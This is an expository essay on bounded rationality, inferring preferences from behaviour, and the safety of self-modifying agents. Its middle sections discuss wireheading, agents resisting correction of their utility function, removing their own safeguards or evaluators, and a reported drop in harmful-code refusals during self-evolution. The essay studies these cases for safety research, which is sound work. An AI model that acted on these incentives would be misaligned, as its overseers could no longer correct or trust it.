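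In data on American drug insurance, patients paid 25% of their costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then all further costs until it reached $5,726. Patients who ignore the future cut back only after they cross the $2,510 threshold, while those who plan ahead cut back as they approach it late in the year. Inferring patience from this requires assuming that a given drug is worth the same to a patient at both levels of spending. This assumption narrows the discount factor to a finite number of values if values very close to 1 are excluded. It leaves a single value if the effect of a choice disappears after one further period of taking the reference option, as in some decisions about when to stop or start afresh.

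Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) showed that the data can also identify the discount factor, together with the payoffs, if we assume enough about the form of the utility function. More complicated discounting requires more assumptions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers people who have a long-run discount factor and an additional one that favours the present. Identifying both factors requires at least two restrictions of the kind used in the insurance example.

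All this work on patience takes beliefs as given. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people know the correct probabilities, and call this "quite a strong assumption". If it is false, the estimates can be badly misleading. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 who wrongly believes there is a 0.0101 probability of everything ending at each step would look like a well-informed person with a discount factor of 0.98.

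### Inferring several faults at once

Another approach is to specify a limited set of possible faults and infer from an agent's behaviour which ones it has. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for agents with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Their agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent may be naive (it doesn't foresee its own changes of mind) or sophisticated (it does), and it chooses with some random error. The inference program starts with uniform probabilities over a bounded range of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, then uses the agent's route to update them by Bayes' rule.

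In one episode, the agent takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but turns off near the end and eats at a doughnut shop, having passed up a closer branch of the same chain. If the agent knows the area, this route is inefficient whichever place it prefers. The program infers that the agent either makes a lot of random errors or is naive and gave in to temptation. In the second case, it must prefer the cafe by a moderate amount, enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the doughnut shop on the way.

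In another episode, the agent takes a long detour to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop. A sophisticated agent would do this to avoid temptation. But if the detour passes a noodle shop that is closed, the agent may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed, and gone to the cafe instead. Both explanations fit the same route, so we could only tell which is right by knowing what the agent believed.

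Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area, and saw these routes after earlier episodes had suggested that it liked the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation. In the second, 31 people explained the first route and 40 explained the second. Without the background information, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation as explanations of the same behaviour, and the program's three leading explanations were the same as people's for both routes.

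In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, by the detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought it did. A version without inconsistent discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so participants may have been evenly split, which weakens the evidence from this agreement. Evans and colleagues also had no independent record of what the agents wanted. They tested the program's inferences against people's, and they list finding another standard for comparison as a priority for further work.

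Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the program, but the program can reach a conclusion because its list of possible planners is short and leaves out the absurd ones.

Even when the type of discounting is known, behaviour may reveal too little about an agent's rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for a later benefit. With a weight of 1/(1+t) after *t* steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so a naive agent goes home. Somebody who enjoyed buying memberships would behave the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents that don't discount exponentially, even perfect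 knowledge of their behaviour generally gives too little information about their rewards to determine which policy is best for them.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

Methods that infer rewards from behaviour have to assume a model of how the agent chooses. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews proofs that a wrong model almost always leads to wrong rewards. When actions vary continuously, even an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. The paper's own method learns the connection between behaviour and rewards from examples. This avoids a hand-written model of the agent, but it requires examples of behaviour for which the rewards are already known.

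The most common model is Boltzmann rationality, which uses the softmax formula with a parameter for how reliably people choose the better option. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that behaviour depends only on the product of this parameter and the rewards, so this is another pair that choices cannot reveal separately. Someone who cares twice as much about everything but has half the reliability parameter would behave in the same way. The paper treats an imperfect expert as a perfect follower of the model with slightly different rewards, much as Mailath and colleagues turn imperfect choice into a wrong utility function. But it requires the same altered rewards to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment considered, whereas the bonuses of Mailath and colleagues are tailored to one environment.

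Developers of language models face the problem when they train on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. The usual method treats all judgements as equally reliable, so a systematic bias ends up in the inferred rewards as if it were a real preference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the reliability depend on the context, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. To do this, developers need information beyond the judgements themselves about which ones are likely to be biased.

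Mistakes can also be informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss eventually vanishes, it can generally learn only which action the agent prefers in each state. Assuming Boltzmann rationality allows stronger conclusions, because how often the agent makes a mistake indicates how much utility it loses by making it. But the paper points out that such an agent would have to know the values of its actions perfectly, which is an odd assumption about an agent of limited ability.

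Uncertainty can help for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer the way people weigh one type of mistake against the other from yes-or-no decisions they make without knowing the facts. A doctor who treats patients only when the chance of disease exceeds 20% considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer can learn this threshold only from doubtful cases. The paper shows that greater uncertainty makes preferences easier to identify, and that observers can sometimes identify them exactly even if the decisions are suboptimal.

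The wrong beliefs may also be the observer's. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines how errors in a model of the environment affect the rewards inferred from people's preferences. In one step, it shows that an inaccurate model of what the sensors report distorts the estimated state most after rare observations, because the calculation divides the model's error by the probability of the observation. Averaged over all observations, the distortion is at most proportional to that error.

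### Choices that tell the four apart

The practical remedy is to offer choices that some of the faults can't affect. If the outcomes are certain and immediate, neither beliefs nor patience can affect the choice, so it reveals utilities. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of phone plans that used this idea. In the last period there is no future to consider, so choices show what people value. Once those values are known, choices in the second-to-last period show how much people discount the future.

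The same method works for the agents in the machine example if each has only the fault described earlier. The misaligned agent overrates the old machine by 0.01, the ignorant agent is wrong about the new machine's chance of working, the impatient agent has γ = 0.98, and the fourth agent is an optimiser with a tolerance of 0.4. The table shows what each would do in three new situations.

| Choice | Misaligned | Ignorant | Impatient | 0.4-optimiser |
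|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, or a certain 0.595 per step from now on | old machine | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Old machine, or nothing for one step and a certain 0.60 per step afterwards | old machine | 0.60 | old machine | either |
| 35 perfect steps and then nothing, or nothing for 35 steps and then perfection | perfection later | perfection later | perfection now | perfection later |

We can identify the misaligned agent from the first choice and the impatient agent from the third. The second choice keeps the expected values of the original problem but removes the uncertainty, so the ignorant agent now chooses correctly.

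The optimiser is harder to identify, because its definition allows either choice in the second situation. If it takes the 0.60, its answers match the ignorant agent's in all three rows. One could then repeat the original problem after convincing the agent that the new machine's chance of working is 0.60. The ignorant agent would now replace the old machine, so if the agent still kept it, imperfect choice would be the only one of the four explanations left. If the agent replaced it, both ignorance and imperfect choice would remain possible, because an optimiser with a tolerance of 0.4 may choose differently the second time.

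## When the agent can rewrite its own policy

The agents so far have each followed a fixed policy. An agent that can edit its own code, or get its operators to edit it, can replace that policy. Tětek and colleagues studied how this affects each of the four deviations and concluded that an ε-optimiser's losses can grow exponentially over time, while the limits on the losses of misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents stay the same. The losses can indeed grow this way, but this has less to do with self-modification than with the point at which they measure ε.

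### Choosing an action and a successor

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by splitting every action into a world action, which affects the environment, and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. The names could be computer programs, with an interpreter that turns each program into a policy. Some policies must be left unnamed, because each policy assigns a name to every history, and there are always more ways to do this than there are names.

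Modification-independence is the assumption that neither the utility function nor the probabilities of percepts depend on the names of policies. Rewriting a policy therefore affects utility only through what the new policy does.

In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. Whether the agent would make such a change depends on how it values the future. Suppose γ = 0.99, the best world action is worth 0.6 at every step, and the alternative is worth 0. The agent can keep its utility function, or it can take the best action once more and install a function that rates everything at 1. Its successor would be indifferent between the two actions, and we assume it would take the one worth 0.

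| Value function | Future judged by | Future actions predicted from | Keep | Install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | future utility function | either policy | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | current utility function | current policy | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | current utility function | successor's policy | 60 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent wants the change. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1, so it no longer needs to win. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it may make the change by accident. Only the realistic agent recognises that the change would lose it almost all of its expected utility.

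### Why a perfect optimiser stays perfect

Everitt and colleagues prove (Theorem 16) that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later installs also acts optimally, as judged by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy acts optimally but chooses a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. That percept has positive probability, so the suboptimal action lowers the value of choosing this successor. Choosing one that acts optimally after every percept would have been better, which contradicts the assumption that the current policy acts optimally. The successor must therefore act optimally too, and the same argument applies to its own successor.

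The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster without changing its behaviour. Its new policy may also prescribe terrible actions for histories that can no longer occur, but this never affects what the agent does.

Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. He assumed that the agent rewrites itself only if it gains by doing so. Theorem 16 drops this assumption and lets the agent break ties in any way.

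### How a small tolerance grows

Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues shows that an agent that is only ε-optimal from the start need not be almost as safe as a perfect optimiser, even when ε is small.

Suppose that at step *t* the agent's expected value loss is δ. Seen from the first step, this loss counts for only γ^(t−1)δ. The agent's total loss at the first step is at most ε, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and hence

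δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

No loss can exceed 1/(1−γ), so the limit is whichever of the two is smaller. The table gives it for ε = 0.01.

| Step | γ = 0.99 (ceiling 100) | γ = 0.9 (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 34 | 0.014 | 0.32 |
| 67 | 0.019 | 10 |
| 459 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 688 | 10 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 | 10 |

With γ = 0.99, the limit doubles about every 69 steps, and from step 918 it guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.9, it guarantees nothing by step 67. Tětek and colleagues observe that heavier discounting makes the decline faster. This is true when time is measured in steps, but much less so when it is measured in horizons. If the tolerance for γ = 0.9 were 0.001, the same share of the ceiling as for γ = 0.99, the guarantee would last until step 89. Both guarantees would then last about nine horizons.

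The earlier example of an agent that takes an action worth 1 for a long time, then one worth 0 forever, shows that an agent's loss can nearly reach the limit. Tětek and colleagues construct this agent as an infinite sequence of policies, each specifying the next. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent switches actions after step 917. Its loss is 0.992 at step 459, where the limit is 0.998, and 100 at step 918. The loss is never less than γ times the limit.

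This comparison uses the best attainable value, while the theorem compares the agent with what would happen if its first policy were restored. At step 1 the agent is still using its first policy, so restoring it gains nothing, although the limit is 0.01. The two comparisons agree from step 2 onwards if we change the example slightly, so that the first policy still names the second at step 1 but would act perfectly if restored later.

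### Perfect optimisers with wrong knowledge

For a perfect optimiser ε is zero, so ε/γ^(t−1) is zero at every step and Theorem 7 reduces to Theorem 16. The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents are perfect optimisers and install only policies that are optimal by their own utility function, belief and discount factor, so their errors stay the same and the earlier bounds apply at every step. A 0.01-misaligned agent can lose up to 2 at step 1, and the bound is still 2 at step 918.

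The limits stay constant, but they need not be low. A 0.01-ignorant agent may lose 99.5 at the first step, while a 0.01-optimiser cannot lose that much until about step 917. The agent may also preserve its errors. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. It may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility under its current beliefs, and so lose a way of finding out that those beliefs are wrong.

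Tětek and colleagues propose a correction to Theorem 16. They argue that its claim of certainty has counterexamples, and their Corollary 15 concludes instead that later policies act optimally "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. (The corollary is worded for ε-optimisers, but its proof requires ε to be zero.) The correction makes no difference under the definitions in either paper. Both require beliefs to give each of the finitely many percepts a positive probability, so every sequence of percepts up to a given step has a positive probability. If the claim failed for even one sequence, it would fail with positive probability, and so would not hold almost surely. A counterexample needs a percept that the agent considers impossible.

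A perfect optimiser must therefore act well even after a percept with a probability of one in a trillion, because a lapse there would lower its expected utility. As the earlier example showed, an agent can act badly after such a rare percept and still be an ε-optimiser.

### The same decline without rewriting

A single fixed policy can behave exactly like the chain in the example. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove in an appendix that every self-modifying policy has an associated "world policy" that never changes, chooses the same world actions after the same percepts and has the same value. The world policy can depend on the whole history, so it can include every later change of behaviour from the start. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves something similar about computation. An agent that revises its own programs by computable steps,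 including the program that makes the revisions, can still decide only questions that were already computable from the resources available to it.

Theorem 7 therefore also holds for agents that cannot rewrite themselves. This reveals a gap in the combined bound on all four faults. For an agent without self-modification, that bound keeps the optimiser's term at ε at every step, but it requires only that the agent is ε-optimal when measured from the first step. The fixed policy above meets this condition and has no other fault, yet it loses 100 at step 918, where the bound is 0.01.

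The bound for later steps requires the stronger assumption that the agent is ε-optimal at every history. If a self-modifying agent's policies also meet this condition at every history where the agent uses them, its loss stays within ε too, so the ability to rewrite its policy doesn't change the guarantee.

The contrast with misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents has the same source. These agents have an ε of zero, and an agent that is optimal from the start is then also optimal at every history it can reach, so they automatically meet the stronger condition. When ε is positive, an agent can be within ε of optimal from the start but fall short by more than ε at a history it can reach.

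### Handing over control

Self-modification can still be dangerous because an agent may be ε-optimal at every history only by running some procedure afresh at every step. The policy alone does not show this dependence, and rewriting can remove the procedure.

A planner that looks 917 steps ahead and replans at every step is 0.01-optimal at every history, by the argument for replanning in the section on impatience. Suppose it chooses between the two actions above and can also install a successor. It may install one that takes the good action for 917 steps and the worthless one forever after, because this successor does as well as the planner itself over those 917 steps. If the planner had stayed in place, it would have detected the problem long before step 918, but a single rewrite at the first step removes that protection.

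Hibbard's condition, that the agent rewrites itself only for a definite gain, would block this rewrite. The condition is unnecessary for a perfect optimiser but useful for a bounded one, though it does not always help. In some environments, replanning at step 2 would sacrifice something within the first 917 steps for a benefit at step 918. The planner at step 1 does not look ahead as far as step 918, so it has a definite reason to stop its later self from replanning.

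Frequent rewriting does no harm as long as each policy in control chooses well. If every policy in the chain takes world actions that fall short of the best by at most 0.01, assuming optimal play afterwards, the discounted shortfalls still add up to at most 0.01/(1−γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99. The total can exceed this bound only if control passes to a policy that makes larger mistakes.

### How much depends on the assumptions

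The model allows the agent to install any named policy at any step. Real agents have less freedom than this, so the upper limits also hold for them. Some may be unable to reach those limits, although the planner needed only one rewrite. Tětek and colleagues expect that an agent in a complex environment could, over time, turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one.

Perfect optimisation prevents decline only under modification-independence, when the agent gets nothing in exchange for the rewrite itself. This is a strong assumption, because saving computing time is one of the main reasons to rewrite a program. Suppose that installing the program that fails at step 918 saves computing time worth 0.01 at the first step. A perfect optimiser with γ = 0.99 values everything from step 918 onwards at 0.0099, so it installs the program and loses 100 at step 918, just like the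 ε-optimiser. A more impatient agent, with γ = 0.98, would accept the same program for a saving worth less than a millionth.

Outside correction can greatly limit the expected loss. Suppose that operators restore the original policy every 100 steps, and that this policy is 0.01-optimal at each history where it takes over. The expected loss can then grow to at most 0.01/0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.027, before the next restoration. By the second part of Theorem 7, restoring such a policy never lowers expected utility by more than 0.01. But the agent may resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a goal into one under which the agent accepts updates through designated channels. Under the paper's conditions, no other such goal performs better by the original standard, and the conversion also removes incentives for deliberate self-modification.

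The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment and rewriting as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows. If the agent is a program running on a computer inside the world it acts on, it is unclear where the agent ends, and so what counts as modifying it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes several attempts to model the agent as part of the world. One makes AIXI uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. The most extreme treats the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world.

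### Systems that test their own edits

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* set out the classic design for a program that rewrites itself safely, which is to change its code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for complex learning systems, and recent work mostly replaces them with tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent that edits its own code, and keeps an archive of the resulting agents and their scores on coding benchmarks.

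The rise in scores does not show that the agents are good at choosing edits. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined 145 edits from the public logs, each of which followed a failure on a particular task. Only 12 repaired that failure, when about 16 would be expected to if the edits were unrelated to the failures that prompted them. The paper also simulated selection among edits whose average effect was zero. The best score had a median of 0.51, close to the 0.50 that the real system reached. In a real run where every working edit replaced its parent regardless of score, the best result in 80 rounds was only 0.23, up from 0.20. An evaluator that the agents cannot edit may therefore account for much of the improvement, and the model behind Theorem 7 has no such evaluator.

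A benchmark score is also weak evidence of what an agent will turn itself into. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This measure is closer to the realistic value function, which also accounts for what an agent's successors will do.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement. The system compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh data, and the allowed error probabilities for all the comparisons add up to at most, say, 5%. One suitable schedule allows the *k*-th comparison an error probability of

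0.05/(k(k+1))

A mistake at the thousandth comparison counts as much as one at the first, whereas ε-optimality from the start gives later mistakes less and less weight. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, but the requirement rises slowly. Under Wu and colleagues' sufficient condition, a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 takes about 2,400 observations for the first comparison and 6,300 for the thousandth. Without this kind of control, errors accumulate quickly. In a test on numerical integration, a system that adopted every change passing a quick screening made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs.

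Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* when fixing an agent's failures improves its performance overall. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks. An edit adds 0.05 to its average reward over all tasks by improving its results on the ones it used to fail, and changes its expected reward on the other tasks by at most 0.05 on average. In the worst case, the edit still raises the overall average by 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the system tests every edit against a condition of this kind, the guaranteed gains add up over time with high probability, until the possible improvements become too small to verify.

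A learner can also damage its ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider learners that change the family of models they choose from. One fits polynomials and raises their degree whenever this seems to improve the fit to its current data. If nothing limits the degree, no fixed amount of data is enough to guarantee good predictions on new cases. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every possible data distribution remains possible if and only if the set of all models the learner could ever reach has limited flexibility. They propose accepting a change only if it improves predictions on separate data by a set margin and keeps flexibility within a limit fixed in advance.

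Their guarantee holds only if the learner cannot weaken this rule, and Wu and colleagues likewise make their test impossible to edit. The planner in the earlier example lacked this safeguard because it could replace the procedure that kept it near the optimum.

These results either compare one version of the agent with the version before or concern whether learning remains possible. None of them limits how far the agent falls below the best attainable value. Comparing only neighbouring versions can miss a slow decline, since 100 changes that each lower the value by 0.01 lower it by 1 in total. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures how far a self-improving model has drifted from the original rather than from its immediate predecessor.

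Such declines occur in practice. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent collect strategies from its past work over three rounds. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, language models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding problems they had set, and their safety on a standard test tended to fall during training. Nobody knows the best attainable value in these settings, so we cannot say what ε the systems had. The declines look more like the effect of omitted features, described in the section on misalignment, than of imprecise optimisation, because the agents were improving at coding tasks that did not reward them for refusing harmful requests.

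## Comparison with models that start from limits on thinking

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents make no mistake by their own standards, so one could object that only the ε-optimiser is boundedly rational. The four definitions also do not specify what causes any of the errors. In other models of bounded rationality, the errors follow from an assumed limit on time, computing power or information.

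### Rational by whose standard

The objection rests on three premises:

1. An agent is irrational only if it fails to do what best serves its own aims, given its own evidence.
2. The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents do what best serves their aims, given what they believe.
3. It need not be irrational to have those aims or beliefs in the first place.

If all three are true, these agents may have the wrong goals or the wrong information, but they are not irrational.

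The first premise is the usual view in decision theory. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that a perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility according to its own beliefs, so it doesn't have to be omniscient. The second premise is true by definition. The third needs a separate defence for each agent.

The defence of the misaligned agent goes back to David Hume, who argued that reason cannot fault an ultimate desire because desires are neither true nor false. By that argument, valuing the old machine's output at 0.60 instead of 0.59 is not irrational.

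The ignorant agent can justify its estimate from its evidence. Suppose it has seen 100 machines of the new type, of which 59 worked. Its estimate of 0.59 matches the observed frequency, and a sample this far off is ordinary if the correct probability is 0.60. The agent that still expected a breakthrough after 500 steps without one cannot justify its expectation in this way.

Impatience is the most disputed case. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He was asking how much a nation should save, so his complaint was at least partly moral. John Rawls, following Henry Sidgwick, held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a rational individual cares equally about all parts of their life. They may give less weight to a later benefit because it is less certain, but not merely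 because it is later.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit challenged the idea that desires cannot be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, but his preference still seems irrational, because nothing about Tuesdays makes pain hurt less. If that is right, a preference for the present could be irrational for a similar reason. But Parfit also thought that people can rationally care less about their distant future if they will have little in common psychologically with their present selves by then.

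Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer a lesser good to a greater one. Economists often treat patience the same way, as a taste like any other. Somebody who prefers a small reward today to a slightly larger one tomorrow has made no error of fact or logic, and if they discount exponentially, they will not abandon their plans either.

Neither view justifies the discount factor that the four-part scheme needs. If Ramsey and Rawls are right, a pure preference for the present is as much a mistake at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.98, and the correct factor can be below 1 only to allow for risk or the difficulty of planning. If patience is a taste, someone must decide whose taste counts before any discount factor can be correct.

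The best reply is that the scheme measures how far an agent falls short of the goals of its designer, or of whoever it acts for, rather than irrationality in this sense. For Tětek and colleagues, that standard is human values. Russell and Subramanian likewise treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the problem the designer has to solve, and the agent's program need not represent it. A chess program that overvalues its knights will lose games, and so fail the person who wanted it to win, even if it is rational by its own standard.

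This reply makes the first premise irrelevant, but anyone who gives it must admit that "bounded rationality" is a misleading name for three of the four deviations. The distinction behind the objection still matters when choosing a remedy. More computing time can help an ε-optimiser choose better, and more data can correct an ignorant agent, but neither will fix a utility function or discount factor that the designer got wrong.

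An agent can be ignorant because it lacks evidence or because it hasn't done enough computation. For example, it may be unsure of a remote digit of π only because it hasn't had time to calculate it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that probabilities estimated with limited computing cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, which require logically equivalent statements to have equal probability. Checking whether two statements are equivalent can take a great deal of computation. Some false beliefs therefore result from too little computation, and Definition 5 treats them in the same way as false beliefs that result from too little data.

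### Stopping at an option that is good enough

The oldest of the models that start from limits is in Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace "economic man", who knows all his options and can calculate the best one, with someone who has the information and computing ability of a real person. His main simplification was to give each outcome *s* one of only two values:

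V(s) = 1 if *s* is satisfactory, and 0 if it is not

The agent then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If the options arrive one at a time, it takes the first that reaches its aspiration level. This rule later became known as satisficing.

Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike because both exceed that price. Simon answered the objection that $25,000 is plainly better by noting that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and so may never choose between the two. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, explain that a run of low bids may also lead the seller to lower the acceptable price, while several bids just below it may lead them to raise it.

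Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he could reduce the number he examined to fewer than 100.

A satisficer can meet an ε-bound only under certain conditions. Suppose an agent inspects options in random order from an unlimited supply, with values spread evenly between 0 and 100. With an aspiration level of 90, it inspects 10 options on average and never loses more than 10. Raising the level to 99 reduces the maximum loss to 1 but increases the average number of inspections to 100. If the supply were limited and contained nothing above 90, an agent with a level of 90 would find no acceptable option until it lowered that level.

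The bound disappears if the agent has a separate aspiration for each feature. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes someone looking for a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This person rejects an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely adequate one for close to $150. Nothing else about the rejected room can make up for the extra mile, so the loss has no fixed limit.

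Thorstad also discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Slote, in which a seller could get more for her house without delay or risk but declines because the lower price is good enough. Slote's theory permits this. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational, since the seller could at least give it to charity. The ε-optimiser may also turn down free money, up to the value of ε. Tětek and colleagues avoid Thorstad's criticism because they count the forgone money as a loss and only limit its size.

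### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian apply the limit to the agent's program instead of its choices. Given a machine M and a set of environments **E** with known probabilities, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs *l* that M can run

where V is the expected utility that results from running *l* on M. A perfectly rational agent would maximise over all possible ways of responding to percepts, including those that no program could carry out in time. A program that finds the best chess move by exhaustive search is no substitute for one, because it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

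One of their examples has three procedures for choosing an action. The quality of the resulting action is 0.2 after 2 seconds of computing, 0.5 after 5 seconds or 0.7 after 7 seconds. A deadline arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the agent must then take the best action it has found. Running only the slowest procedure is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time 30% of the time. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth

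0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

No other order does better, although the 5-second procedure alone is equally good. An agent that could find the 0.7 action instantly would get 0.7, which is 0.45 more than the bounded-optimal agent gets, but no program that the bounded-optimal agent's machine could run would do better than that agent.

In a simulated mail-sorting facility, the machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives. At the most productive sorting speed, a bounded-optimal sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure, with no extra computing power.

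The difficulty is finding the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't identify the best one for chess. For simple sequences like the one above, they prove that an agent can learn a nearly optimal program. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best of its length, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the truth, the program loses at most

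ε + 2ε_q

with high probability. The factor of 2 has the same origin as in Lemma 8. But the bound limits only the loss relative to the best program, which may itself be far from the ideal.

They also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any rival on the original machine. This allows one program to serve for many kinds of deadline. The program first uses the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then starts again with the best method for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. A machine four times as fast makes up for the time spent on earlier runs, because a program interrupted after *t* seconds will already have completed a run designed for at least *t* seconds on the original machine.

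### Costs of thinking in human minds

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt bounded optimality to psychology. For a single decision, they look for the heuristic *h*, among those the brain can execute, that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost of using h]

The cost covers the time and mental resources that the person could have used for something else. To apply the formula, a researcher has to specify the available mental operations, the cost of each, and the environment the person has adapted to.

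Applied to the search above, the formula yields an aspiration level instead of assuming one. Suppose that inspecting each option costs 0.5. If the agent already has an option worth A, inspecting one more brings an expected improvement of

(100 − A)²/200

Searching is worthwhile as long as this exceeds 0.5, so the agent should stop at the first option worth at least 90. On average, it gets 95 and spends 5 on the search, for a net value of 90. Holding out for at least 99 would raise the average value to 99.5 but the average search cost to 50. The tolerance of 10 therefore results from the search cost, and if the cost were four times as high, the tolerance would double to 20. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adaptive aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems of this kind.

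The model can also explain particular errors people make. When one option pays off 70% of the time and another pays off the other 30%, people tend to choose the first about 70% of the time instead of always. An agent would do the same if it imagined a single outcome and picked whichever option won in it. It would be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always chose the better option. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority would raise its accuracy only to about 61%, which may not be worth the extra time. Lieder and Griffiths similarly attribute an exaggerated fear of flying to limited attention, which people may sensibly devote to the most extreme outcomes.

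Resource-rational explanations risk being too easy to find. When a prediction fails, researchers using the method revise their assumptions about the task or the mind's limitations, and with enough freedom to add penalties to the model, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal. The approach does still yield predictions that can fail. In some perceptual tasks, for instance, people gather more evidence before deciding than is optimal under the model. Lieder and Griffiths think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the principle as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging people.

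### Paying for information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, represent all limits on thinking by a single price. The agent starts with probabilities Q(x) of choosing each option, which reflect what it knows before deliberating, and deliberation changes them to P(x). It chooses P to maximise what they call the free energy:

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

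The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how much information it takes to get from Q to P, and 1/α is the price of that information in units of utility. The solution is

P(x) = Q(x)e^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all options start out equally likely and we write T, the temperature, for 1/α, this is the softmax formula.

With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the agent chooses the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(Δ/T)), so its expected loss is

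Δ/(1 + e^(Δ/T))

The table gives some values for T = 1.

| Difference in value Δ | Chance of choosing the worse action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
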